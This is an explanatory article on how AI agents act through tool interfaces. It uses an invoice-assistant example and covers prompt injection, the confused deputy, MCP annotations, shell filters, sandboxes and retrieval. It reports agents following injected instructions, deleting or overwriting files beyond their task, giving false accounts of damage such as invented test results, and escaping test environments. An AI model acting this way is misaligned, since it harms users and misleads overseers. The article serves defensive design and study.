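# Interfaces between AI systems and the world: retrieval, tool calls and proposed changes

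## What it means for an AI system to act through an interface

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Producing the sentence "I have paid the invoice" does not move any money. A second program must recognise a payment request in the model's output and carry it out. Engineers call this program the host, or sometimes the harness. A model and a host that exchange requests and results in a loop make up an agent.

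The interface layer is the software between the model and the things it can affect, and every request must pass through it. Those things make up the state, which is whatever persists outside the model and can change, such as files, database records, accounts and sent messages. The layer may be thin, a few dozen lines that run whatever the model requests, or it may hold rules, records and a queue of changes that wait for a person's approval. It matters for safety because it is ordinary software, which people can read, test and restrict far more thoroughly than they can yet do with a model. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) accordingly places the critical security boundary of such systems at tool execution rather than text generation.

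A small firm, for example, might use an assistant of this kind for its supplier invoices. The assistant reads the firm's mail, looks suppliers up in a register, and proposes payments and changes to suppliers' records. A bookkeeper accepts or rejects these proposals.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the bookkeeper types a question: has Harrow Paper sent its March invoice? The host sends the question to the model together with a list of operations that the model may request. Each entry has a name, a description in plain words and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and values that a request may contain. The model's output then takes one of two forms, an answer in prose or a request for an operation. For this question it would probably be a request, something like

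`{"operation": "search_mail", "query": "Harrow Paper invoice March"}`

Such a structured request is a tool call, and the mailbox has not yet been accessed when the model writes it. The host parses the line and checks whether its rules allow the search. If they do, the host runs the search with its own code and its own password for the mail server. It then appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces either another request or an answer for the bookkeeper. The loop ends when the output contains no request or when the host stops it, for instance at a length limit.

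The companies that sell models describe the arrangement in much the same way. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* lists five steps, in the third of which the application runs the code. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, teaching material for programmers, adds that the host also controls whether the model gets another turn.

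Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put the loop into notation. Write M for the model, f for a tool, and D for the set of states that the outside data can be in. Slightly simplified, their definitions are

- M : messages × tool descriptions → tool call or reply
- f : D × arguments → D × result

A tool starts with the data in one state and produces a result, leaving the data in a possibly different state. The data, D, does not appear in the first line, so in this notation the model can change the data only through a tool that the host runs. This is slightly idealised, because a reply can also affect the world through the person who reads it. For example, a bookkeeper who believes a wrong answer may pay an incorrect bill.

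The host need not belong to the firm that uses the assistant. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, and the customer's application is usually notified only after the operation has finished. A firm cannot have its own software check each of these requests beforehand, so it has to trust the provider's checks or leave the tool switched off.

### Three kinds of request

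A model can make three kinds of request, which differ in what the host does with them. When the model *retrieves* information, the host reads a message or a record and returns text. When the model makes a *call*, the host runs an operation that takes effect at once, such as sending an email. When the model *proposes* a change, such as a payment of €1,240 to Harrow Paper, the host only stores the description. A proposal has no effect until something other than the model accepts it. The *commit* is the step that then makes the change lasting or visible to others. All three kinds of request have the form of a tool call, with a name and arguments, so a programmer can turn a call into a proposal by rewriting the host's code without changing the model.

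The assistant has six operations.

| Operation | Kind | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | retrieve | lists the messages in the accounts mailbox that match a query |
| `read_message` | retrieve | returns the text of one message and its attachments |
| `look_up_supplier` | retrieve | returns a supplier's entry in the register, with contact details and bank account |
| `send_reply` | call | emails a reply to the sender of a message, at once |
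| `propose_payment` | propose | stores a draft payment: supplier, invoice number, amount |
| `propose_supplier_change` | propose | stores a draft change to a supplier's entry: old value, new value, reason |

Retrieval mostly leaves the state of outside systems unchanged, though Costa and colleagues point out that even a web search can leave traces an outsider can observe, for example in a site's visitor statistics. The content it returns is a greater difficulty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts every read as an event that needs authorisation, just like a write. The inbox shows why, since any stranger can put text into it for the assistant to read. The same review cites a study of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built for action.

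Older office software would do the firm's job by direct access. A script holds the password of the supplier database and sends it commands, and the database executes any command that the script's account permits. An account that may update the table of suppliers may update every row, at any time and for any reason. Firms can accept this because a programmer wrote the script beforehand and someone can read what it will do. A model, however, composes its requests as it runs, partly from text that strangers wrote. With an interface layer, the host keeps the password, and the model can only name an operation and fill in a few fields, which the host can check one request at a time. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding on each action in this way instead of granting a broad credential at the start. The difference between the two approaches is one of degree, because an interface layer that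 offered an operation called "run any database command" would give the model direct access again.

### Older ideas behind the arrangement

Programmers had reasons to keep data behind a fixed set of operations long before language models existed. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program was an indexer that sorts every rotation of every line of a text. In one design, every module worked directly on the stored lines, so changing how they were stored meant changing every module. In the other, a single module stored the lines and the rest of the program could access characters only through its functions, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding, and its purpose was to make programs easier to maintain, not more secure.

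Barbara Liskov and Stephen Zilles turned the principle into something a programming language could enforce. In their abstract data types, published in 1974, a type of object comes with a set of operations, and other programs can reach the objects only by calling those operations. In *A History of CLU*, Liskov (1992) recalls that an earlier language, Simula 67, already grouped data with procedures but did not stop programs from bypassing the procedures. The restriction takes away some of a programmer's local freedom but makes the whole program easier to reason about. Liskov also thought that Parnas had gone too far in wanting to hide the code itself from other programmers, since enforcement makes it safer to let them read it. That disagreement also applies to agents. Anthropic's models receive a tool's schema and its results but never the code behind it. The supplier register does not depend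 on this secrecy for protection, because a model that knew the name of every table could still reach the tables only through its six operations.

An abstract data type guards mainly against careless colleagues. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, addresses deliberate attacks by people with a legitimate account on a shared computer who write programs to reach files above their clearance. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. The system must always invoke it, and any exempt program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small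 enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it works.

Anderson then applied this standard to a real system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended the confinement for most of the time that the operating system was working on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the standard either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

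In an agent, the monitor is the component that checks each tool call against a policy, a rule about which calls may run. Chinaei's monitor evaluates every call by explicit rules and leaves no part of the decision to the model under scrutiny. This seems right by Anderson's test that a monitor be small enough to verify, which a model with billions of parameters could hardly pass. However, the monitor may not observe everything the agent does. *Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor at the level of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, and its design puts the check further out, on all input and output. *Tether* (2026) notes that earlier monitors for agents assume structured calls with a known meaning, which an agent at a command line does not supply.

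Anderson's check controls who may access which file. Businesses also worry about a clerk who is allowed to open the ledger but writes a false entry in it. David Clark and David Wilson designed their 1987 integrity model to address that problem. In their model, people can change protected data only by running procedures that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. A double-entry booking, for example, changes two accounts by matching amounts. The system keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which data. It treats data from outside as unreliable until a certified procedure has either converted it into valid data or rejected it. Clark and Wilson also wanted duties kept separate. In a purchase, if different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, fraud requires a conspiracy. The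 assistant's two proposing operations follow this pattern, since whatever drafts a payment cannot also approve it.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can go wrong by using its own permissions for someone else's purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the firm's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the file for debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

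Every check in this story ran and worked as designed. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the staff, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records could not pass a capability for them.

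Researchers who study agents differ on how broadly they define a confused deputy attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term only when the agent is allowed to access a resource and the user giving the command is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets it. Other researchers include cases where the person who benefits is not a user of the system and has only placed text where the agent will read it.

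A prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that the model follows as an instruction, although the people who run the system meant it only as data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example, reported by the news site The Record, of a recruiter who uses a model to assess CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model follows the line instead of assessing it as part of the document.

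This happens because the model receives instructions and data in the same string of text. The host labels each message by role (system, user, model or tool) but then joins the whole conversation into one string, as Costa and colleagues describe. That string contains both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which words typed into a form ran as commands, and programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, argues that prompt injection cannot be fixed this way. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between them, so the agency calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection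 risks*, the agency considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate such attacks.

Hardy's remedy still works on the other side of the interface, where the model's reasoning does not matter. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) applies it to systems that serve several customers at once. The tool has no field for the customer whose data it should read, so no text can cause the model to fill in the wrong one. For the same reason, the assistant's `propose_payment` has no field for a bank account, and the host takes the account from the register. This precaution also guards against ordinary mistakes, such as the model misreading a genuine invoice.

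### An email about a bank account

A message arrives in the accounts mailbox under the name of Harrow Paper's sales manager, with an invoice for €1,240 attached. It asks the firm to send this and all later payments to a new account. The request may be honest, since companies do change banks, or it may come from a thief who knows who the firm's suppliers are. The message can be dangerous even without hidden text, because the assistant's job is to pick up requests like this. The firm wants the assistant to treat the message as evidence that somebody has asked for a change, but a model may treat it as an order to make the change.

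Suppose the model does treat the email as an instruction. It requests Harrow Paper's entry from the register, then requests `propose_supplier_change` with the new account number and gives the email as the reason. The host stores the draft and returns a result that describes the change as pending, so that the model does not proceed as if the register had changed. If the model also proposes to pay the invoice, and the bookkeeper approves the payment before the account change, the money goes to the old account. Replying to the sender is the only operation that takes effect immediately, so a reply could send Harrow Paper's current bank details outside the firm before anyone had reviewed it.

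If the model had a database password, the same misjudgement about the same email would already have changed the register. Because the model has only the six operations, the misjudgement adds a line to the bookkeeper's queue instead, and where the money goes now depends on whether the bookkeeper calls the number in the register or the one in the email.

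## Tool calls, from single-purpose operations to a full command line

Every entry in the bookkeeper's queue starts as a few lines of text from the model. Suppose that Harrow Paper's March invoice is genuine and the assistant drafts the payment. At the start of the conversation, the host gave the model a definition of the operation in JSON, a common text notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "propose_payment",
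  "description": "Store a draft payment to a registered supplier. No money moves until the bookkeeper approves it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": { "type": "string" },
      "invoice_number": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_eur": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["supplier", "invoice_number", "amount_eur"],
    "additionalProperties": false
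  }
}
```

The host uses the name to find the right piece of its own code. The model uses the description to judge when the operation fits, and no program checks that the description is accurate. The last line of the schema forbids additional fields, which a schema otherwise allows. Without that line, a request with an extra `bank_account` field would still count as valid, and the firm would depend on the host's code to ignore that field.

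The model's output is then a request like this:

```json
{
  "name": "propose_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Harrow Paper",
    "invoice_number": "HP-0317",
    "amount_eur": 1240
  }
}
```

### Making the request fit the schema

A model writes a tool call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Without further constraints, the model will occasionally omit a bracket or write "about 1240 euros" where a number belongs. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, recalls that OpenAI's earlier modes for structured output usually produced valid JSON but never guaranteed it.

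Constrained decoding provides the guarantee. As Pan (2026), in *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output*, describes it, the software works out before each choice which tokens could still lead to a text that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of tokens that are still possible, the new probability is

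p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has just written `"amount_eur":` and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 1, 0.1 to the digit 9 and 0.3 to a quotation mark. The schema requires a number, and a quotation mark would begin a string, so its probability drops to zero. The probabilities of the two digits rise to 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14. The request will fit the schema unless a length limit cuts it off.

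OpenAI adopted the method in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that with it, OpenAI's new model matched complex schemas in 100% of test cases, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Some of that difference may exist because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, still distinguishes this method from an older "JSON mode", which ensures valid JSON but not the right fields.

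The guarantee covers structure only. A draft for €1,420 instead of €1,240 fits the schema, and so does a correct amount for an invoice that the firm paid last week. Pan compares a schema to the type signature of a function, which specifies that the function returns an integer but doesn't ensure that the integer is correct. Pan also says that mistaking valid structure for correct content is the most common way for well-formed nonsense to reach users, but gives no count to support this. The constraint can also hide a problem. If the scan of an invoice is illegible, the schema still requires a number, and the decoding software removes every token the model could have used to indicate that it couldn't read the amount. A designer can prevent this by allowing an empty value in that field.

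After parsing the request, the host looks up the operation's name among those it offers and checks the arguments against the schema, because it should not assume that the model's provider did so. It then makes the checks that this schema cannot express, such as whether the register contains Harrow Paper and whether invoice HP-0317 already has a draft payment. If the request passes every check, the host stores the draft and returns a result to the model, such as a draft number and the status "pending".

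At this point the firm knows only that the request is well formed and names one of six operations. The amount could be wrong, and the request might not serve a purpose anyone at the firm authorised. A draft the model wrote because of a thief's email has the same form as one the bookkeeper asked for.

### A common protocol for other people's tools

So far, all six operations belong to the firm's own host. The firm may also want tools that others run, such as its accounting software supplier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how a host finds and calls such tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that programmers now download MCP's software libraries more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year.

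A program that offers tools through MCP is a server, and the part of the host that connects to it is a client. The client mainly sends two requests, `tools/list` to get the server's tool definitions, which look like the one above, and `tools/call` to run one of the tools. Harrow Paper's payment request would go unchanged inside a `tools/call` message, which adds a message number, the protocol version and the client's identity.

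*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires servers to validate all inputs and distinguishes two kinds of failure. For an unknown tool or a malformed message, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. When a well-formed request fails for another reason, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with an explanation. The client should pass the explanation to the model, which can then correct the request and retry. A message that invoice HP-0317 already has a draft would reach the model this way.

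The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Under earlier versions, client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server had to keep track of it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement explains that each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. Each request also gives the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block calls to particular tools without reading the message body. The headers include a call's arguments only where the server has marked particular fields for copying.

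A server that has to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, now returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The specification warns that this identifier is "a name, not a capability". Unlike Hardy's capability, it doesn't carry permission, so the server should check on every call whether the caller may access the batch.

The list of tools must not change as a side effect of other requests, but it may depend on the caller's permissions and change over time. Anyone who has reviewed a server's tools therefore has to review them again when the list changes. According to the protocol's official site, Model Context Protocol, hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before running any tool, but MCP cannot enforce this itself.

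### Why "read-only" is a hint

A server can attach annotations to a tool, which are short statements about its behaviour. Four of them answer yes-or-no questions.

| Annotation | What the server states | If the server states nothing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | assume that it does |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something | assume that they may |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | assume that it is not |
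| `openWorldHint` | it deals with parties outside a closed system | assume that it does |

Clients mostly use tool annotations to decide whether to interrupt the user. A tool that a trusted server marks as read-only might run without confirmation, while a destructive one prompts the user to confirm. However, nothing ensures that an annotation matches what the tool's code does. A March Model Context Protocol (2026) post points out that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An annotation can also be wrong by accident, for example because a programmer changed the tool and forgot to update it.

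When the idea first came up for review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from servers they don't otherwise trust. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for C# programmers, applies this even to a tool's display title and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. In practice, as the March post acknowledges, most clients treat installing a server as sufficient proof of trust.

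The post distinguishes hints from contracts. A rule that is useful only if the annotation is true belongs in software that can enforce it, such as network controls or a sandbox. A policy engine can still use a hint alongside other evidence.

Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool, so it misses risks that come from combining tools. The post uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. The invoice assistant meets all three conditions through `look_up_supplier`, `read_message` and `send_reply`. The first two are read-only, but a client that approved them automatically for that reason would let a supplier's bank details and a stranger's instructions into the same conversation.

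### Experiments that change only the interface

Two papers from 2026 kept the agent's model fixed and changed the software around it.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, starts from a lost reply. Suppose the assistant calls `send_reply`, the email goes out, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The model receives only a timeout. It would have received the same timeout if the email had never left. Sending again is wrong in one case and necessary in the other. Let h and h′ be the two histories, Γ(h) what the interface shows the agent after history h, and S(h) the set of safe next actions. The interface is ambiguous if

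Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and S(h) ∩ S(h′) = ∅.

A better model may guess more accurately which history it is in, but it can't be right in both, because its input is the same. The designer of the interface can either make the histories look different, for instance with an operation that reports whether the email went out, or make one action safe in both. If the host acts only once on requests with the same identifier, the model can safely retry. For `propose_payment`, the supplier and invoice number could serve as the identifier.

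Wang tested such changes with three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) on six types of task, producing 2,385 rows of results. Within each comparison, Wang kept the task, starting state, model and fault the same. The test software injected the faults at fixed points and scored each run by the system's final state, regardless of what the agent reported.

| Fault in the test | What the better interface offered | Effect, in percentage points |
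|---|---|---|
| the connection breaks during a call | a way to resume the same call | recovery +100 |
| the running program loses its memory | a record of progress stored elsewhere | recovery +100 |
| the reply disappears after the action took effect | protection against repeats | duplicate actions −56.9 |
| data or permissions change after planning | a check at the moment of writing | unsafe changes −50.0 |
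| the tool reports the wrong outcome | a way to look up the real outcome | false final claims −27.8 |

The two 100-point differences follow almost directly from the design, since an agent that has no way to resume a call will not resume it. The other rows are more informative, because a careful model might have avoided those errors unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one test. Looking up the real outcome improved the accuracy of final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious about what it reported. When Wang repeated the two safety tests with a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate actions and three unsafe changes, and the better ones produced none. Since every fault was deliberate, the figures measure how much an interface helps once something has gone wrong, but not how often that happens in a working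 office.

The same experiments compared an interface that lists every tool in full with one that shows short summaries and supplies a full schema on demand. With catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools, the shorter listing saved about 4,000 tokens on average, and the models found the right tool just as often.

In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) used a program to improve the host. They first classified the failures of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by what went wrong first. In some runs, the model described a sensible action in prose, so the host had nothing to execute. In others, the call was valid but wrong. For example, a database exercise required an exact value, but the model submitted an explanation, which the schema accepted because both are strings. Some runs got stuck repeating the same steps, and the rest failed because of reasoning errors.

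A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then studied the failed runs and proposed changes to the host in six rounds. These changes could clarify the tool descriptions, add short procedures from earlier runs to the prompt, repair or block faulty calls before they ran, and interrupt loops. A change stayed only if it raised accuracy on the training tasks. On new tasks, the small model's average accuracy rose from 27.9% to 59.5% in four environments of the AgentBench benchmark, and from 36.3% to 71.0% in three simulated customer-service environments. In the airline environment, the model lost 61.7% of its accuracy when the check before execution was removed.

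The researchers then gave the same host software to other models without further changes. It helped in 132 of the 144 combinations of 18 open models and eight environments. The average gain was much smaller for the strongest models they tried (2.8 percentage points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Strong models seem to make fewer of the mistakes that such software catches. Xu and colleagues measured only whether agents completed their tasks, in environments with fixed rules, so their results are evidence that better interfaces make agents more useful but provide little evidence about harm.

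### When one tool can do almost anything

An operation such as `propose_payment` can only store a draft, so a monitor can infer most of what the call will do from its name. Coding agents usually also have a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Its tool definition may have a single field, `command`, that holds a string. Constrained decoding then guarantees that the model supplies a string, but what the call does depends on the string's contents. The MCP specification includes a milder example, `execute_sql`, which has one field for a region and another for a query that may be any text.

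A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, has the same property, and so does a browser. A request to click at a certain point on the screen looks the same whether the button there opens a newsletter or confirms a bank transfer.

Engineers accept this because no fixed list of operations covers everything a programmer does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six widely used coding agents, all of which have built-in operations for reading, writing and searching files, and a shell for everything else. The host carries out the built-in operations with its own code, so it can check the path of every file. With a shell command, the host only starts another program, which does the work. A rule that stops the built-in reading tool from opening a file of passwords therefore does not stop a shell command from printing the same file.

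Most of these hosts also compare the text of a command with a list of patterns before running it. The list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has 120 rules in about 4,700 lines of code. Such filters are unreliable, since many commands can delete a file, and a harmless-looking command can do many things. For example, when an agent runs the normal command to build a software project, a component that an attacker has tampered with may read the user's private keys during the build, and a filter can't detect this from the command's text. A user who gives an interpreter blanket permission has in effect approved every program it might run.

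### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of vulnerabilities. In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating an attack. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

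Among the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell reads as the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Of the cases whose reports allowed a judgement about recovery, 40% involved some permanent loss.

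The agents' own messages were an unreliable source of information about the damage. Where the reports recorded a reaction, the agent acknowledged the harm in 21% of cases. It carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results.

The researchers attributed each report to one or more causes, so the numbers overlap.

| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
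|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The model followed instructions from an attacker | 21 |
| A protection in the host failed or did not apply | 147 |
| The host's fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had switched off approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt did not show what the command would do | 31 |

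Prompt injection appears in only 7% of the reports, though it gets most of the attention in writing about agent security. Ordinary mistakes, such as deleting files when asked to archive them, are far more common. In 28 cases the user had given a suitable instruction, but the model could not follow it because the host had dropped it from the conversation when shortening a long session.

Public reports are a skewed sample because people write about spectacular losses more readily than small ones, and a password leak may go unnoticed. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, so the study can't show how often sessions cause damage, and the 97 reports about Claude Code against 28 about Copilot don't show that either is safer. The study's breakdown of causes is probably more reliable than any estimate of frequency drawn from it.

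### Sandboxes as a second boundary

If the text of a command doesn't show its effect, the host can restrict the effect directly by running the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The operating system applies the limits whenever the program tries to open a file or a connection, whichever command led to the attempt. This resembles Anderson's reference monitor, which had to check every access.

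Suppose the firm gives its assistant a code interpreter for adding up a supplier's invoices. The only file in the interpreter's sandbox might be a copy of one spreadsheet. The sandbox might have no network access, or access only to a few named sites. The host would keep the passwords for the mailbox and the supplier register outside the sandbox, so a program inside could not use them even if the model had written it on a thief's instructions.

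The program can still ruin the sandbox's copy of the spreadsheet. If the firm allows a network connection, anything in the sandbox can leave through it. The program can also produce a wrong total. If the assistant copies that total into a draft payment, the error leaves the sandbox even if files and connections are restricted.

Tight sandboxes can also interfere with legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox either blocked such work, such as running a project's tests, or failed to protect files and credentials inside it. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, OpenCode had no sandbox for shell commands, and Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot used one only if the user switched it on. Codex and Cursor had theirs on by default, but when a command failed inside the sandbox, they offered to run it again outside. After enough such offers, some users turn the sandbox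 off. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and lets the user restore earlier versions. It also prompts the user before sensitive files are opened, because reading a secret can't be undone.

Sandboxes can also fail outright. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments.

### Measuring what an agent can do alone

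When an agent combines built-in operations, shell filters, approval prompts and sandboxes, it is hard to tell from the settings what the agent can do. To find out, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. They then examined 13 configurations of three coding agents by reading the source code and running experiments. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of participants, such as the assistant, the user or an automatic reviewer, who could bring it about.

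Two numbers summarise a configuration. If X is the full list, R the set of outcomes that somebody can bring about, and m(x) the size of the smallest sufficient group for outcome x, then

- reach: v = |R| / |X|
- separation: m̄ = the average of m(x) over all x in R

A separation of 1 means that a single participant suffices for everything within reach. Some of the results were as follows.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Assistant alone | m̄ |
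|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, "yolo" mode | 552 | 545 | 1.013 |

Full access lets Codex do hardly anything that it couldn't already do with approval, but the share of reachable outcomes that it can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's plan mode blocks the built-in file-editing tool but leaves the shell available, and all 537 outcomes remain within the assistant's reach. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

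Extra agents don't necessarily add a check either. A helper assistant started by Codex inherits the main assistant's permissions, so both can act alone. A required reviewer does add a check, and when Gemini CLI's automatic review is on, all but 11 outcomes also need the reviewer's participation. The measure counts a reviewer as a full participant even if it approves everything, and it shows which outcomes are possible without estimating how likely they are. The researchers may also have missed some routes, so the assistants may be able to do more than the table suggests.

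The study also found that checks on individual commands can fail in Codex and OpenCode, because the rule meant to catch a command misses some forms of it. In Codex, an assistant could then delete files inside the project without a reviewer, but the sandbox still prevented it from deleting files outside the project without approval. OpenCode had no sandbox, so there was no other safeguard when the check failed. Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses privately to both developers in September 2026 and left the working details out of their paper.

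By the same measure, the invoice assistant can send an email on its own but cannot change Harrow Paper's bank account without the bookkeeper. If the firm gave it an unconfined shell on the computer where the host keeps the database password, it could change the account on its own too. Its list of tools would still include `propose_supplier_change`, with the same description and schema.

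## Reading sources through search and fetch

Three of the invoice assistant's six operations only read data. When the bookkeeper asks when Harrow Paper's March invoice is due, the answer is in a supply contract that arrived as an email attachment two years ago. The model never saw this contract in training, so the host has to find it and copy the relevant passage into the conversation. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the host supplies the wrong passage, the bookkeeper may pay on the wrong day, even though every request fitted its schema.

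### From a question to a passage

The model first has to decide whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The host's instructions account for part of such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions, but on only 478 under those written for GPT-5.3-chat.

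If the model decides to search, it writes a query such as "Harrow Paper contract payment terms". Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries that models wrote from them had fewer than 15. Models often searched several times for one prompt, adding dates, places and names. The host chooses which collection the model can search. `search_mail` covers only the accounts mailbox, so the assistant won't find a contract that the firm keeps somewhere else.

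The search software then ranks the documents by the words they share with the query, by closeness in meaning, or by both, and returns the first few. In the donated conversations, the average number of results per query ranged from 5 for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT. The search engine also affects which sites a model reads. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's.

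The host must also decide whose access rights limit the search. The assistant's host logs in to the mailbox with its own password, so a search covers every message there, whoever is asking.

A search often returns only short excerpts, and reading further takes another request. OpenAI's *Web search* lists three actions: searching the web, opening a page and searching within a page. The host can limit how much text an opened document adds to the conversation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for example, cuts a document off at a token limit if the programmer sets one. By Anthropic's estimate, an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. A limit of 10,000 tokens would be enough for most emails, but it might cut off a long contract before the clause on payment. In newer versions of its search tool, Anthropic lets the model write code that filters the results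 before they enter the conversation. This saves tokens, but the model can't detect whether the filter removed something important.

Finally, the host adds the passage to the conversation, with or without information about its origin. Each of Anthropic's search results includes the page's address, title and date of last update. A fetched page also has a time of retrieval, though the tool may return a stored copy older than the live page. For the contract, the host should pass on the email's sender and date, because without them a contract from 2024 and an amendment from 2026 can look much the same. The host can also label the passage with how far the firm trusts the sender.

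### Quotations that the host copies

Retrieval makes an answer easier to check because the host can keep a copy of every passage the model received. If a model states a payment term from memory, a bookkeeper has to find the contract before checking the term. If the model retrieved the contract, the text is already available, and a citation can show which part to read.

The simplest kind of citation is one the model writes itself. It may include a title, a link and perhaps a quotation, all generated like any other text, so the model can misquote a document or cite one that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats a missing source and a source that fails to support the claim as distinct failures. Missing sources are now fairly rare when models search the web. Amani and colleagues found that 1–2% of the cited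 addresses were invented.

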